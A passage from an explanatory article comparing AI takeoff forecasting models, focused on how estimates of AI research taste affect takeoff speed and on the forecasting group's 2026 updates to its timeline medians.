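This is the only one of the three models that uses how fast AI has crossed the human range as a direct input. To estimate how quickly research taste will improve as effective compute grows, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. This estimate seems to be the main reason why the model gives a very fast takeoff a lower probability than the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, did. Davidson's model uses the distance across the human range in Go but not the time AI took to cross it. Eth and Davidson's analysis uses neither, though its figures for software progress come partly from narrow domains such as image recognition.

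Research taste is hard to estimate this way. Most tasks with a good record of human and AI performance have clear scores, whereas it may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right. AI could therefore acquire taste more slowly than the record suggests. It could also learn it faster if developers train AI on the results of the thousands of experiments they already run.

The group's 2026 updates changed its forecasts of when takeoff starts more than how long it lasts. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median dates for fully automated programming about a year and a half earlier, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues also moved their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks earlier by a similar amount, so the expected time between the two milestones hardly changed.
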